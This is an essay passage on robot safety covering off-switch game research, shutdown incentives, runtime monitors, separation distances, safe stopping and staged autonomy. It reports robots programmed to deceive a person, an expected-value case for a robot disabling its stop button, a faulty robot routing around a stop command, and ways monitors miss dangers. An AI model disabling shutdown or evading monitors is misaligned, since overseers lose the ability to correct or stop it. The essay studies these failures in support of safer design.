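Here d is the distance in metres. A person standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre or more away scores almost 1. Between experiments, the researchers changed only the line of code that determined which score Walter maximised.

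| Version | Score that Walter maximises | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The woman's | Points out the correct button if she heads for the wrong one |
| Competitive | His own | Goes to the correct button himself, whatever she does |
| Aggressive | The woman's, with a minus sign | Points her to the wrong button if she heads for the correct one |

Each of these robots did what its programmers had written, so the experiments are evidence about misuse, not about robots escaping control. Changing a line of code could also make a simple reactive robot drive into people, but misleading someone requires predicting how she will respond, which a reactive robot doesn't do. Walter's prediction was crude, and a real player would presumably stop trusting him after losing a couple of times. A robot with a better model of people could be more helpful to them, but also better at deceiving them.

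The result changed Winfield's mind about ethical robots. He had thought their benefits outweighed their risks, but in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he doubted whether driverless cars and other safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all. He worries that a manufacturer could program robots to exploit customers, that users or technicians could choose bad ethics settings, and that hackers could alter the settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars. He considers hacking the most serious risk because explicit ethical rules concentrate much of a robot's behaviour in a few lines that an attacker can change. Encryption would help unless the attacker stole the keys.

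He still supported prediction as a way to avoid collisions, and promoted the corridor experiment enthusiastically a few months later. But the two cases may not be so different. The corridor robot avoids danger because its software subtracts a very large penalty from the score of any dangerous action. If somebody changed the subtraction to an addition, the robot would presumably seek out the others instead. Whatever protects the ethical rules from tampering should protect the collision rules too.

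### Why a robot might avoid being switched off

A model of its own body doesn't give a robot a will to survive, though people often associate self-awareness with one. The Columbia arm's self-model predicts only which points in space the arm occupies. It has no input for whether the power is on, and its output doesn't rank one result above another. Making the model more accurate wouldn't change either fact.

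A motive to avoid shutdown requires a goal, and a prediction that being stopped would defeat it. The robot also needs some action that makes being stopped less likely. Take a delivery robot that scores 10 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise, and suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will press its stop button on the way. Leaving the button alone is worth

0.95 × 10 = 9.5

and disabling it is worth 10. A robot that maximises its expected score will disable the button unless doing so costs more than 0.5. Nobody had to program a fear of death. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the best-known version of this argument, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

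The corridor robot had a goal and made predictions, but its simulator contained only robots and walls, so it could not predict being switched off. If someone added a person reaching for an off button to the simulator, and the safety rules treated being switched off as harm to the robot, the engine would reject any action that let the person reach the button. A designer who gives a robot a rule for protecting itself therefore has to make sure that falling into a hole counts as harm and being switched off doesn't.

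The coffee argument is less general than it sounds. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, and that one of them may be respecting what people want. Suppose the delivery robot also loses 20 points if it keeps going when somebody wanted it to stop. Disabling the button is now worth

10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9

which is less than 9.5, so it leaves the button alone. Thorstad's main target is the claim that it would be hard to shut down an AI about to cause a catastrophe, and he thinks that claim needs much stronger assumptions about what such an AI would value. Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, and researchers have also tried such experiments with robots run by language models, but the evidence so far is too narrow to support general conclusions.

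### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues look for a robot that would leave its off switch alone without needing a special penalty. Their robot aims only to do what is good for a particular person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, or defer to her by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

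Say the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If she always judges correctly, the three choices are worth:

Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switch itself off: 0

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to a person works better because she blocks the action only when it's bad, so the robot avoids the losses and keeps the gains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who always judges correctly, and does strictly better if the action could be either good or bad.

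People make mistakes, of course. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 when e is below 0.4, so the robot should defer to anyone who errs in fewer than 40% of cases. Here the possible gain and loss are equal, so the person only has to be wrong less often than the robot would be. That becomes difficult when the robot is very confident.

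| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who errs 2% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.8 | 40% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.8 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.7 | 1% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 9.8 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring to a person, even one who never makes mistakes, and it loses if the person ever does make one. Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot can also be certain of its goal when that goal is wrong.

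Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve this, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available.

The robot in this game is uncertain about what people want, whereas the Munich robot is uncertain about its own skill. A robot might be certain that it can lift a vase but not know whether the owner wants it moved, and a better body model wouldn't help it find out.

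However, a bad body model could make the robot defer less. Suppose a robot has the wrong length for its gripper, so it calculates a 99% chance that a movement will turn out well when the true chance is 60%. It would then calculate that acting is better than deferring to a supervisor who errs 2% of the time. At the true chance, deferring to her would be worth almost three times as much as acting.

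### What the game leaves out

How much human error the robot tolerates depends on the stakes as well as on its confidence. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is 90% sure its owner would like a certain hotel. The booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to +90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. Because asking gains so little, it stops being worthwhile once about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, for example because she misheard the question or doesn't know what she wants.

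Neth also doubts that every robot would value information. Designers might reasonably choose a decision rule that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a rule can lead the robot to avoid evidence that might mislead it. His most damaging point is that the game was meant to spare designers from specifying a goal exactly, but they now have to specify the robot's initial probabilities well enough, which may be just as hard. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and describes the original paper's assumptions about both as typically unrealistic.

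An error in a robot's code can leave it with no reason to obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10% chance of having a plus sign where its reward function should have a minus. In half of those cases the faulty robot causes a loss of 50, so the average loss is 2.5, which outweighs anything the robot could gain. Telling it to shut down doesn't help, because it calculates that the harmful action is good whatever the person wants. If the programmers make it obey the stop command automatically, the person can gain an average of 0.9 from the robot. But the loss returns if the robot can take a route that avoids the place where the command works.

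This objection is serious because people most need an off switch when something else has already failed. The robot in the game preserves its switch because it calculates correctly, so a fault in the calculation can disable that protection too.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops another assumption, that the person knows everything relevant that the robot does. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

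| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to approve only when she has the new system, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the assistant sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same goal.

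This objection applies especially to robots that model themselves. A robot that has just relearned the shape of its damaged arm has information that its supervisor lacks. Acting on it without asking may be better for both of them, but the supervisor still loses control in the ordinary sense. Showing the supervisor more doesn't always fix this, because Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less. A display of the robot's condition is worth having for other reasons, but it doesn't guarantee more deference.

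The game also consists of a single decision, and the robot can learn what the person wants only from her response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide by itself.

### Designing a robot to accept shutdown

Some researchers try to remove the motive to resist shutdown without making the agent uncertain about its goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Because it doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one, it has no reason to resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this would work even if the agent were certain of its goal. Thorstad objects that the approach sacrifices a lot. In small simulated worlds, agents trained this way choose more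 or less at random between a short run and a long one, even when they could achieve far more in the long one. A robot built like this might be as likely to let its battery run flat as to recharge it.

Conitzer explores the opposite approach, making shutdown the system's main goal. The off button would be behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable system could get past, so a weaker system would do useful work instead. He acknowledges that the system might find a destructive way to shut itself down, or that people might come to depend on it before it succeeds in shutting down. Robots add another problem, because switching off a walking machine can make it fall on somebody.

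Ranking the goals seems more practical. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward score can meet all five usual requirements for accepting correction, across a class of problems in which an agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. It instead proposes separate safety scores that take priority over the task score.

The delivery robot's 20-point penalty for overriding someone's wish to stop keeps it from disabling the button when the parcel is worth 10. When the parcel is worth 30, however, leaving the button alone is worth 28.5 and disabling it is worth 29. If the robot's goals were ranked instead, it would first compare how its options affect shutdown and consider the parcel only to break a tie, so no parcel would be valuable enough to justify disabling the button. The ranking would still depend on the robot correctly predicting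 which of its actions interfere with the button. Engineers can avoid relying on that prediction by wiring the button to work whatever the planner calculates.

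## What keeps a self-reliant robot within limits while it works?

Even a hard-wired stop button helps only if somebody presses it in time. An arm moving at one metre per second travels about 25 centimetres before an alert person can react. Robots that work near people therefore need automatic limits as well.

These limits restrict how much harm a bad plan can do, but they don't improve the plan itself. Most of them depend on a measurement of where the robot is, so an error in the self-model can undermine both the plan and the limit that should contain it.

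### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to use a controller that engineers can't verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that does the work but has no safety guarantee, a much simpler safe controller that can bring the machine back to safety, and a runtime monitor that switches between them. The architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on dangerous equipment and update software on running systems, which is similar to a robot changing its own policy.

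*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the safe controller doesn't have to be able to do the job. A learned policy might sort parcels while the safe controller can only brake. Engineers can analyse braking thoroughly, but they can't do the same for a large neural network.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still succeed. Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a wall at speed v = 2 m/s, and its safe controller slows it at a constant rate b = 2 m/s². It needs

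v² / 2b = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre

to stop, so the monitor must switch at least a metre from the wall, plus whatever distance the robot covers during the switch. If the floor might be wet, engineers may be able to prove a braking rate of only 1 m/s². The monitor then has to switch two metres from the wall, and on dry days the policy loses a metre of space that it could have used safely.

Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to recover some of that space. They prepare several safe controllers in advance, calculate where each is reliable in the current conditions, and switch between them. Their system stayed safe when they introduced faults, and it prevented a controller trained by copying demonstrations from becoming unsafe.

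The wall example assumes that the monitor has the right distance. Suppose an arm's planner and monitor share a learned self-model and the shoulder sensor that slipped by 5°. Both then get the hand's position wrong by 87 millimetres, so the monitor can't catch the planner's mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that copies of a system remain vulnerable to design faults and to anything else they have in common, so a backup should use different algorithms or different sensors. Robots that relearn their bodies need such backups more than most robots do, but Nguyen and colleagues found that current safeguards for self-improving humanoids largely overlook changes to the body model.

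A monitor can still use the self-model if it also has a measurement that doesn't depend on it. This could come from a second sensor on the joint or a laser scanner on the wall. The monitor could also set a limit on motor current, which rises when the arm pushes against something the model doesn't contain. Such checks can be crude, like the comparison of wheel speeds that finally stopped the Cruise car. If two sources disagree, the monitor can slow the robot first and leave the diagnosis until later.

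### How far away a person has to be

For industrial robots that share a space with people, the limit is often a distance. It comes from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which the 2025 edition of the main standard for industrial robots partly incorporates, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. A robot has to slow down or stop when somebody comes closer than the protective separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula:

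S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

It adds the distances the person and the robot can move before the robot has stopped, plus the possible errors in measuring where they are. For example, a person might walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the specification's default, while the robot moves towards the person at 0.5 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to brake, and its sensors locate the person to within 0.10 metres.

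| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.25 × 0.4 | 0.10 |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensing field before detection | Zero for this sensor | 0.00 |
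| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | Given | 0.10 |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's own position | Given | 0.01 |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.06 |

The braking term uses half the robot's speed, which is its average during a steady slowdown. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) makes the same simplification. C is zero because the example assumes a depth camera. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, argue that such a camera monitors a continuous volume, so its depth error is already included in Z_d. With a light curtain that detects objects of 30 millimetres or more, C would be 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres.

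Three quarters of the required distance is what the person walks before the robot stops, so making the robot stop sooner is the most effective way to let people come closer. The robot's uncertainty about its own position adds only one centimetre.

With the slipped shoulder sensor, that centimetre becomes 87 millimetres and the total rises to 1.14 metres. The extra eight centimetres are easy to provide if somebody has noticed the slip. If nobody has, and the hand is closer to the person than the monitor calculates, the person could reach the hand about 0.05 seconds before it stops. At that moment the hand would be moving at only about 6 centimetres per second, which is probably harmless unless the hand is holding a blade.

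Published values for Z_r differ a lot even for conventional arms. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats it as negligible, typically 0.1 millimetres. Bricher and Müller compared the hand position from their kinematic model with the one from the manufacturer's model and found average differences of 7 to 11 millimetres along the three axes. The smaller figure matches an arm's repeatability, which is how closely it returns to the same place, but a highly repeatable arm can still be a centimetre from where the software puts it. For a learned self-model, Z_r should be larger than the typical error. Chen and Tan's model had a median error of 6.4 millimetres, so half of its errors were larger.

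Some researchers try to shorten the distance by recognising what is approaching. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell people from delivery vehicles, and setting a smaller distance for the vehicles. Bricher and Müller use neural networks to locate a worker and, in some versions, individual body parts. Instead of stopping, their robot slows to a speed at which a collision shouldn't injure that body part. It tightened screws on an engine block in over 15% less time than it did with a laser scanner.

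But safety then depends on recognising people correctly. One method Bricher and Müller tested failed to detect people in certain poses, and they describe their system as a feasibility study that is not ready for deployment. Clothing and helmets also hide body heat from a thermal camera. A cautious design would keep the robot at the full distance from any object it had not positively identified as a machine.

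### Limiting one command at a time

A Simplex monitor is abrupt, since the complex controller has full control up to the boundary and none beyond it. A control barrier function tightens the limit gradually. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, and require every command u to satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here x is the robot's state, ḣ is how fast h would change under the command, and α is a positive number. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it is allowed to approach.

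Suppose a hand moves straight towards a wall and has to stay at least 5 centimetres away, so h is the distance to the wall minus 5 centimetres. Approaching at speed v reduces h at rate v, so the rule becomes v ≤ αh. With α set to 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 100 cm/s when h is 50 centimetres, 20 cm/s when h is 10 centimetres, and not at all when h is zero. It may back away at any speed.

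A safety filter uses the rule to correct the policy's commands, changing each as little as possible:

u_safe = argmin ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to the rule above

With 10 centimetres left, the filter leaves a command of 15 cm/s unchanged and reduces a command of 30 cm/s to 20 cm/s. Engineers can put such a filter after a neural network without knowing how the network works.

The filter does need to know where the hand is. If the calculated distance to the wall is 87 millimetres too long, the hand will touch the wall while h is still 37 millimetres, and the filter will be allowing 7.4 cm/s. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, handle such errors by guaranteeing less. Their robot may overstep the boundary slightly, by an amount that depends on the largest disturbance d:

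h(x) + γ(d) ≥ 0

The function γ grows with the disturbance d, which can be a push, imperfect tracking of a movement or an error in the body model. Engineers can widen the margin to absorb the overshoot, but only if they have a reliable upper bound on d. An unnoticed slipped sensor could cause a disturbance larger than that bound. Lee and colleagues tested the filter on a real humanoid as it walked, copied an operator's movements and balanced on one leg, and report that the filter kept the robot within several limits at once in real time.

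In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) learned the size of the error from experience. They recorded a G1 humanoid walking under a learned policy, trained a second model on the difference between its expected and actual motion, and built that uncertainty into the filter. The robot then avoided obstacles indoors and outdoors. The filter guarantees safety only with a certain probability, so some risk of collision remains by design.

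*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test in which an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the arms of a G1 robot. The robot stood in front of two neighbouring safety switches, where touching the wrong one matters a great deal. A filter kept the tool on the robot's wrist at least 5 centimetres from the switch the operator had not selected. If the tool reached that boundary and the command still pushed it towards that switch, the arm returned to its starting pose and waited for the operator to authorise it again.

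The operator worked the selected switch in 10 of 12 rounds and never operated the wrong one. With so few rounds, the true rate of wrong operations could be as high as about 22%. In a separate simulated task with push-buttons, the robot finished safely in all nine attempts with the filter and in five of nine without it.

This setup avoids several of the harder problems. People marked the switches and walls in the camera image, the robot built its model of the scene once while standing still, and it didn't walk during the task. The arm's return to its starting pose also runs outside the filter, so somebody has to make sure the way back is clear.

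### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

If a filter or monitor fails, the traditional last resort is the red emergency stop button. Pressing it cuts the power, which stops an arm bolted to the floor. But a humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting the power makes it collapse, possibly onto somebody. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*, the usual alternative is to have the robot stand in a neutral position with its arms at its sides. People can then attach it to a harness and switch it off.

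Moving to that position can be dangerous too. The robot may be on a slippery floor, have people close by or be holding something. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, therefore estimate a separate quantity for every moment of a task:

V(x) = the probability that a stop begun in state x ends in the neutral position, with no fall or collision on the way

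A monitor can warn an operator, or start the stop early, when V gets too low. To train the monitor PRISM, researchers had a G1 take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it across a room and put it down. They replayed the recorded movements in a simulator, triggered a stop at thousands of different moments, and noted which stops failed. They then trained a neural network to predict the outcome, collecting extra examples where its predictions were worst. Stopping was riskiest while the robot was picking up the object or putting it down, and mostly safe while it was walking. In this task, most failed stops were collisions between the upper body and nearby equipment rather than falls.

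The best way to stop also depends on the job. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that stopping halfway through a physical action can create risks, so engineers should approve an exit in advance for each stage. For a robot pouring hot water, the exit might be to tip the kettle upright and hold it. If a robot is lowering a heavy part onto a worker's bench, finishing the movement may be safer than freezing with the part in the air. He also distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault, because a robot can still be working safely after its authority to do the job has ended.

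He recommends withdrawing permission at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. But random tests can easily miss a short dangerous stage. If an action lasts 20 seconds and is dangerous to interrupt for only half a second, each test has a 2.5% chance of hitting that half-second, and testers need about 120 attempts to be 95% sure of hitting it at least once. Simulation makes that many attempts practical. It can also concentrate them on the risky moments, as PRISM does.

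### Falling with less damage

Sometimes a robot can no longer stop without falling. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that handles such falls for the G1. A small neural network monitors the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements. When it detects that a fall is unavoidable, a second policy replaces the walking controller and is designed to land the robot with as little damage as possible.

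The researchers trained the landing policy in simulation with penalties for hard impacts. An impact on the head or hands counted 1,000 times as much as the same impact on the shins or shoulders, and 2,000 times as much as one on the torso or thighs. The robot learned to lower its pelvis, brace with its elbows and turn its hands out of the way. It sometimes twisted its waist by 180°, which no person could do.

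| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak contact force, simulation | Letting the walking controller carry on | 68.3% lower |
| Peak contact force, simulation | Motors only resisting movement | 59% lower |
| Peak impulse, simulation | Motors only resisting movement | 18% lower |
| Peak impulse, real robot | Motors only resisting movement | 22.1% lower |

The headline figure of 68.3% comes from a comparison with the weakest alternative in simulation. The result on the real robot looks much less impressive, but it is about what the simulation predicts for a similar measure, so the policy seems to have transferred well.

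The fall detector gave an average of 0.41 seconds of warning and misclassified 0.06% of stable moments as falls. At 50 checks a second, it would raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because the recordings came from robots that were deliberately disturbed, and the real robot had no false alarms in controlled push tests. But a false alarm makes a stable robot drop to the ground, so the number of false alarms in a normal working day matters more than the error percentage.

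SafeFall's training penalizes damage to the robot and awkward movements, but not hitting a bystander. A robot that swings its torso round as it falls could hit someone it would have missed if it had simply collapsed. SafeFall also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although falls on stairs are likely to be among the worst.

### A humanoid that sits down

Agility Robotics, a company in Oregon, unveiled a humanoid called Digit 5 in September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, but the company designed this one to work without them. When its sensors and software detect people nearby, it can stop, or sit down before they get close so that it has much less far to fall. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves.

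Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which Agility's robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. It kneels because the lower position makes it easier to keep stable, not out of fear. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said that the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects, and it can also move out of the way.

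All of this comes from the company, and neither article reports an independent test. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but that is little evidence of their safety near people, because the earlier models worked behind barriers. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines.

An independent test would have to measure how long the robot takes to sit down, including while holding a full 50-pound load. If it took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 metres in that time, so someone who stepped out from behind a shelf two metres away could reach the robot before it finished sitting. Testers would also need to count how often the robot fails to detect a partly hidden person, and how often it sits down when nobody is there.

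### When should a robot ask for help?

Stopping and sitting are responses to danger, but a robot can also be unsure what to do when it is safe. It could ask for help whenever its confidence falls below some level, such as 80%, but a neural network's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. A network that is 80% confident might be right only 60% of the time.

Conformal prediction corrects for this by using past cases with known answers. In 2023, researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind applied it to robots that plan with language models, in a method called KnowNo. The language model proposes several possible next steps and assigns each a probability. For each past case, the software calculates

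score = 1 − probability assigned to the correct step

It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With n past cases and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every step with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 in a new situation. If exactly one step remains, it acts, and otherwise it asks.

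Suppose somebody tells the robot to put a cup away. If the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to the cupboard, 0.15 to the dishwasher and 0.05 to the bin, only the cupboard is likely enough to remain an option, and the robot goes ahead. If the probabilities are 0.48, 0.44 and 0.08, the cupboard and the dishwasher both remain, so the robot asks which one the person meant.

The correct step will be among the remaining options at least 90% of the time, on average, as long as new situations resemble past ones. This holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor, because more options then remain and the robot asks more questions. But the 10% error limit applies to all instructions together. If the robot asks for help with 50 instructions out of 100, all ten errors could fall among the 50 it handles alone, making it wrong one time in five when it acts alone. The method also treats all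 errors alike, so putting the cup in the wrong cupboard counts the same as putting it in the bin.

How often a robot asks for help matters as much as how often it makes mistakes. If each robot asks six questions an hour and each question takes a person two minutes to answer, one person can supervise at most five robots, with no time for anything else.

KnowNo deals with uncertainty about what to do next, not uncertainty about the robot's body. A robot with a slipped shoulder sensor may be certain which cup to pick up and still knock it over. PRISM covers part of this gap, since it can alert an operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely. PRISM uses an idea from conformal prediction to choose its training examples, but its monitor doesn't come with the same guarantee. Its measured error rates show the trade-off between missed dangers and needless alerts.

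| Test of PRISM | Unsafe moments missed | Safe moments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, strictest setting | 0.6% | 38.0% |
| Simulation, middle setting | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Simulation, loosest setting | 18.5% | 1.1% |
| Recorded movements of the real robot | 5.9% | 30.0% |
| Simulation, normal friction | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Simulation, higher friction | 25.3% | 8.5% |

The first three rows are from one experiment and the last two from another. On the real robot's movements, the monitor caught about 94% of the unsafe moments, but it also flagged nearly a third of the safe ones. That test used five runs of one task, and the correct answers came from replaying each stop in the simulator. Sun and colleagues argue that a monitor that catches over 99% of unsafe states can meet the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial reliability grade. That claim seems premature, because only the strictest setting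 reached 99%, it did so in simulation, and the figure leaves out failures of the sensors, computer and motors.

The last two rows show what can happen when conditions change. When the researchers increased the friction in the simulator beyond the range used in training, the share of unsafe moments that the monitor missed more than doubled. With more grip, the robot's feet no longer slipped slightly during a sudden stop, so the robot tipped over them, in a kind of fall the monitor had not been trained on.

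An operator would probably not have noticed that the monitor missed more unsafe moments at higher friction, because it called for help about as often. Unsafe moments made up 30.5% of the test at normal friction and 36.8% at higher friction. Combined with the monitor's error rates, these shares imply that it flagged about 33% of all moments in both cases, while the share of moments that were both unsafe and unflagged rose from about 3% to 9%.

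Conformal prediction has the same weakness. Its guarantee covers only situations like those in the calibration data. In an unfamiliar kitchen, a language model can be confidently wrong and leave the robot with a single option, so the robot doesn't ask for help. Something else therefore has to check whether the robot has left familiar conditions, for example by measuring the floor's friction or by having a person review a random sample of the decisions the robot made alone. New conditions should stay outside the robot's operating domain, meaning the places, tasks, speeds and conditions in which it may act by itself, until somebody has recalibrated the system for them.

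## How can autonomy be widened in steps, and what have such programmes shown?

The operating domain is one of several things that people can widen. Suppose a robot carries linen around one floor of a hospital at night. The hospital could widen the robot's domain by letting it work on a second floor or during visiting hours. It could also let the robot make a new kind of decision, such as whether a damaged wheel is still safe to use, or let it modify itself by keeping what it learns about its body from one night to the next. The hospital could buy 20 more robots, or move the person who supervises the robot from the corridor to a control room across town.

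A good record on one of these is weak evidence about the others. After a year of night shifts, for example, the robot has met hardly any visitors. If the hospital adds visiting hours and nightly learning in the same week and the robot then hits a bed, engineers won't know which change to reverse. Making one change at a time is slower, but it makes failures much easier to explain.

### From simulation to working alone

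For each new task or place, a careful programme usually goes through something like these stages:

| Stage | What the robot does | What would justify moving on | What should send it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Acts only in software | It copes with ordinary work and simulated faults, and the simulation matches measurements of the real robot | The real robot moves differently from the simulated one |
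| Advice only | Proposes actions while a person does the work | Its proposals are safe, especially where the person would have done something else | A dangerous proposal of a kind that no test covered |
| Supervised action | Acts with somebody close enough to stop it | Enough hours in which nobody had to prevent harm | Supervisors have to step in more often |
| Remote backup | Acts with nobody nearby, but can call for help | It stays safe while it waits, and staff can keep up with the calls | Unanswered calls, or trouble that the robot didn't report |
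| Unsupervised action | Acts with nobody watching | | Any harm, or a near miss that nobody can explain |

The advice-only stage is low-risk because a bad proposal hurts nobody, but the robot never has to recover from its own mistakes, since a person keeps correcting the situation. In the supervised stage, it is easy to count only accidents and miss other failures. If a supervisor grabs the linen robot just before it hits a patient, the robot has failed even though there is no accident to log.

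A gate is a test that the robot has to pass before people widen its autonomy or install an update. People need to agree beforehand on the evidence it requires, name a person or committee with the power to refuse the change, and set conditions for reversing it. Reversal also has to stay possible. For example, a hospital that dismisses its porters once the robots work alone can't return to supervised action the next morning.

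Researchers have begun to design such gates for particular professions. *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* proposes that nurses train robots in a virtual copy of their own ward, first by demonstration and then through reinforcement learning. The robot would have to meet targets that matter to nurses before it had any contact with patients. The framework is conceptual, so there's no evidence yet of how many unsafe robots its gates would stop.

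### How many hours are enough?

Suppose harmful failures happen at random, at a steady rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record that long would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that a robot causes fewer than one harmful failure per 100,000 hours, its makers need about 300,000 hours of operation without one. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 18 months to complete those hours.

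That is the best case, because if one harmful failure happens along the way, the bound becomes about 4.7/n and the same fleet needs more than two years in total. Good robots can also fail the test by bad luck. A robot that causes one harmful failure per million hours on average, ten times better than the target, has about a 26% chance of causing at least one in 300,000 hours.

Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose one near miss in 50 leads to harm. The target then corresponds to one near miss per 2,000 hours, and 6,000 hours without a near miss would be enough. The 100 robots could complete those hours in eight working days. But this method requires knowing the ratio of near misses to harm, which may change when the robot moves from a warehouse to a ward of frail patients.

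The formula also applies only if the robot and its surroundings stay the same throughout, and a robot that modifies itself doesn't. If all 100 robots install a shared update every night, each version works for only 800 hours. Even 800 hours without a failure can't rule out an average of one failure every 267 hours. If each robot modifies itself separately, each version works a single eight-hour shift on one machine, and a shift without a failure can't rule out an average of one every three hours.

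Engineers would keep some of the earlier evidence after each update, since a change to the gripper probably doesn't affect the wheels. But they have to argue that the old evidence still applies, and such arguments can be wrong even when a company writes and tests every update itself.

Changing one part of a robot's software can make an unchanged part dangerous, as happened in 2025 at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Its cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature caused no trouble with school buses until a software release that August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its red lights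 were still flashing.

The cars hit nobody, but police issued 12 citations. The first known case was on 22 September, and Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. A year after that, the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. One of its reasons, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, was that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. Those later incidents mean that either the fix did not fully remove the old fault or that fault was not the whole problem. Their larger number doesn't prove the fix failed, because they come from nearly a year of driving by a large fleet, while the earlier incidents come from only about two months.

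### NASA's Remote Agent

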